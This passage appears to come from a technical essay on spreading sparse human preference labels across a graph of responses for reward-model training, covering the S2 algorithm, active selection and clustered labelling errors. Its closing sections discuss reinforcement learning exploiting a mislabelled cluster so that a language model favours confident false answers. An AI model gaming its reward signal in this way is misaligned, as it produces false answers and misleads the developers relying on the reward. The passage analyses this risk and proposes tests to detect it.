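In the text-message task of Pukdee and colleagues, propagation with rules labelled 49% of the training messages. About 92% of those labels were correct, excluding the half credit that the reported accuracy figures give each missing label. Another method labelled 96% of the messages, with about 80% correct. The models trained on these two sets were 96.8% and 96.1% accurate, so labelling twice as many messages brought no clear benefit. Plain propagation labelled only 9% of the messages, and the resulting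 model was still 94.3% accurate.

A threshold doesn't help when the graph is confidently wrong, as it would be about a false Moon-landing sentence surrounded by correct ones.

### Choosing where to collect new labels

The developer could also spend more of the labelling budget where neighbours conflict. The *S2* algorithm (Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu, 2015) requests labels for random nodes until it has two with opposite labels. It then finds the shortest path between any two nodes with opposite labels and requests a label for the midpoint. After each answer, it removes any edges found to join nodes with different labels and repeats the search. On a path of 16 edges, four more labels are enough to find where the label changes.

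The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of boundary nodes, which are those with at least one neighbour of the other class. The algorithm works well when good and bad responses form separate clusters. But if each response has ten neighbours, and each neighbour has a 70% chance of sharing its label, only about 3% of responses (0.7¹⁰) have no neighbour with a different label. The other 97% would be on the boundary, so the algorithm would save almost no labels. Even with 99% agreement, nearly 5,000 of 50,000 responses would be on the boundary.

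Noise further increases the number of labels needed. Dasarathy and colleagues handle it by asking for each label several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, their guarantee for a pool of 50,000 requires about 77 answers per response to keep the added chance of failure to 5%. Fewer might be enough in practice, but 500 labels would still cover few responses.

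Evidence is mixed on whether actively choosing which pairs to label improves preference learning, and most of the methods tested rely on a model's uncertainty instead of conflicts on a graph. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains in reward-model accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also obtained stronger reward models from actively chosen pairs, but it leaves an interface for human annotators to future work, so its labels apparently came from models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based selection with random choice at equal budgets and found random choice hard to beat.

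*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on crowdsourced human labels for simulated control tasks, and none did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. The paper suggests that differences between annotators were responsible, since its own method had worked with simulated labels from a single consistent judge. A developer with labels from many people therefore can't count on active selection to greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Testing smoothness still requires a random sample, because labels chosen for their conflicts overrepresent the least smooth parts of the graph.

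### Why errors that share a region are riskier

A reward model can average out many independent labelling mistakes, but propagation tends to produce mistakes in groups. Propagated values are averages of the human labels, so when 500 labels determine the values of 49,500 other responses, each label's influence is equivalent, on average, to setting 99 of those values alone. Individual labels have the most influence where labels are rare. If a tight cluster of 1,000 responses contains only one human label and that label is wrong, nearly the whole cluster gets the wrong value.

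The pool's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are clustered, since 1,000 scattered errors and 1,000 errors in one cluster both leave 98% of the labels correct. But suppose the cluster consists of confident false answers, and the reward model learns to score them above everything else. If 1% of a language model's responses are of this kind, the highest-scoring of 64 responses will be one of them 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Reinforcement learning could make such responses even more common. Scattered errors have no such pattern to exploit, as long as the reward model doesn't memorise individual responses.

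The averaging rule spreads an error to its neighbours, and reinforcement learning is known to exploit flaws in reward models. That a language model trained on propagated preference labels would therefore shift towards responses in a mislabelled region is an inference, which no published experiment seems to have tested. MemReward's coin-flip test changed each predicted reward separately, so it gives little evidence about errors that occur together. A better test would reverse all the predicted rewards in one cluster, reverse the same number at random in another run, and compare how often each trained model writes responses like those in the cluster.

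A developer can keep collecting human labels during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does this for questions with checkable answers, acquiring selected labels during reinforcement learning. For preferences, the highest-scoring responses are probably the most useful to check. If a mislabelled cluster makes up 2% of the original pool, a random sample of fifty responses would include one from that cluster on average. But if the language model had started to exploit the cluster, many of its fifty highest-scoring new responses would belong to it.
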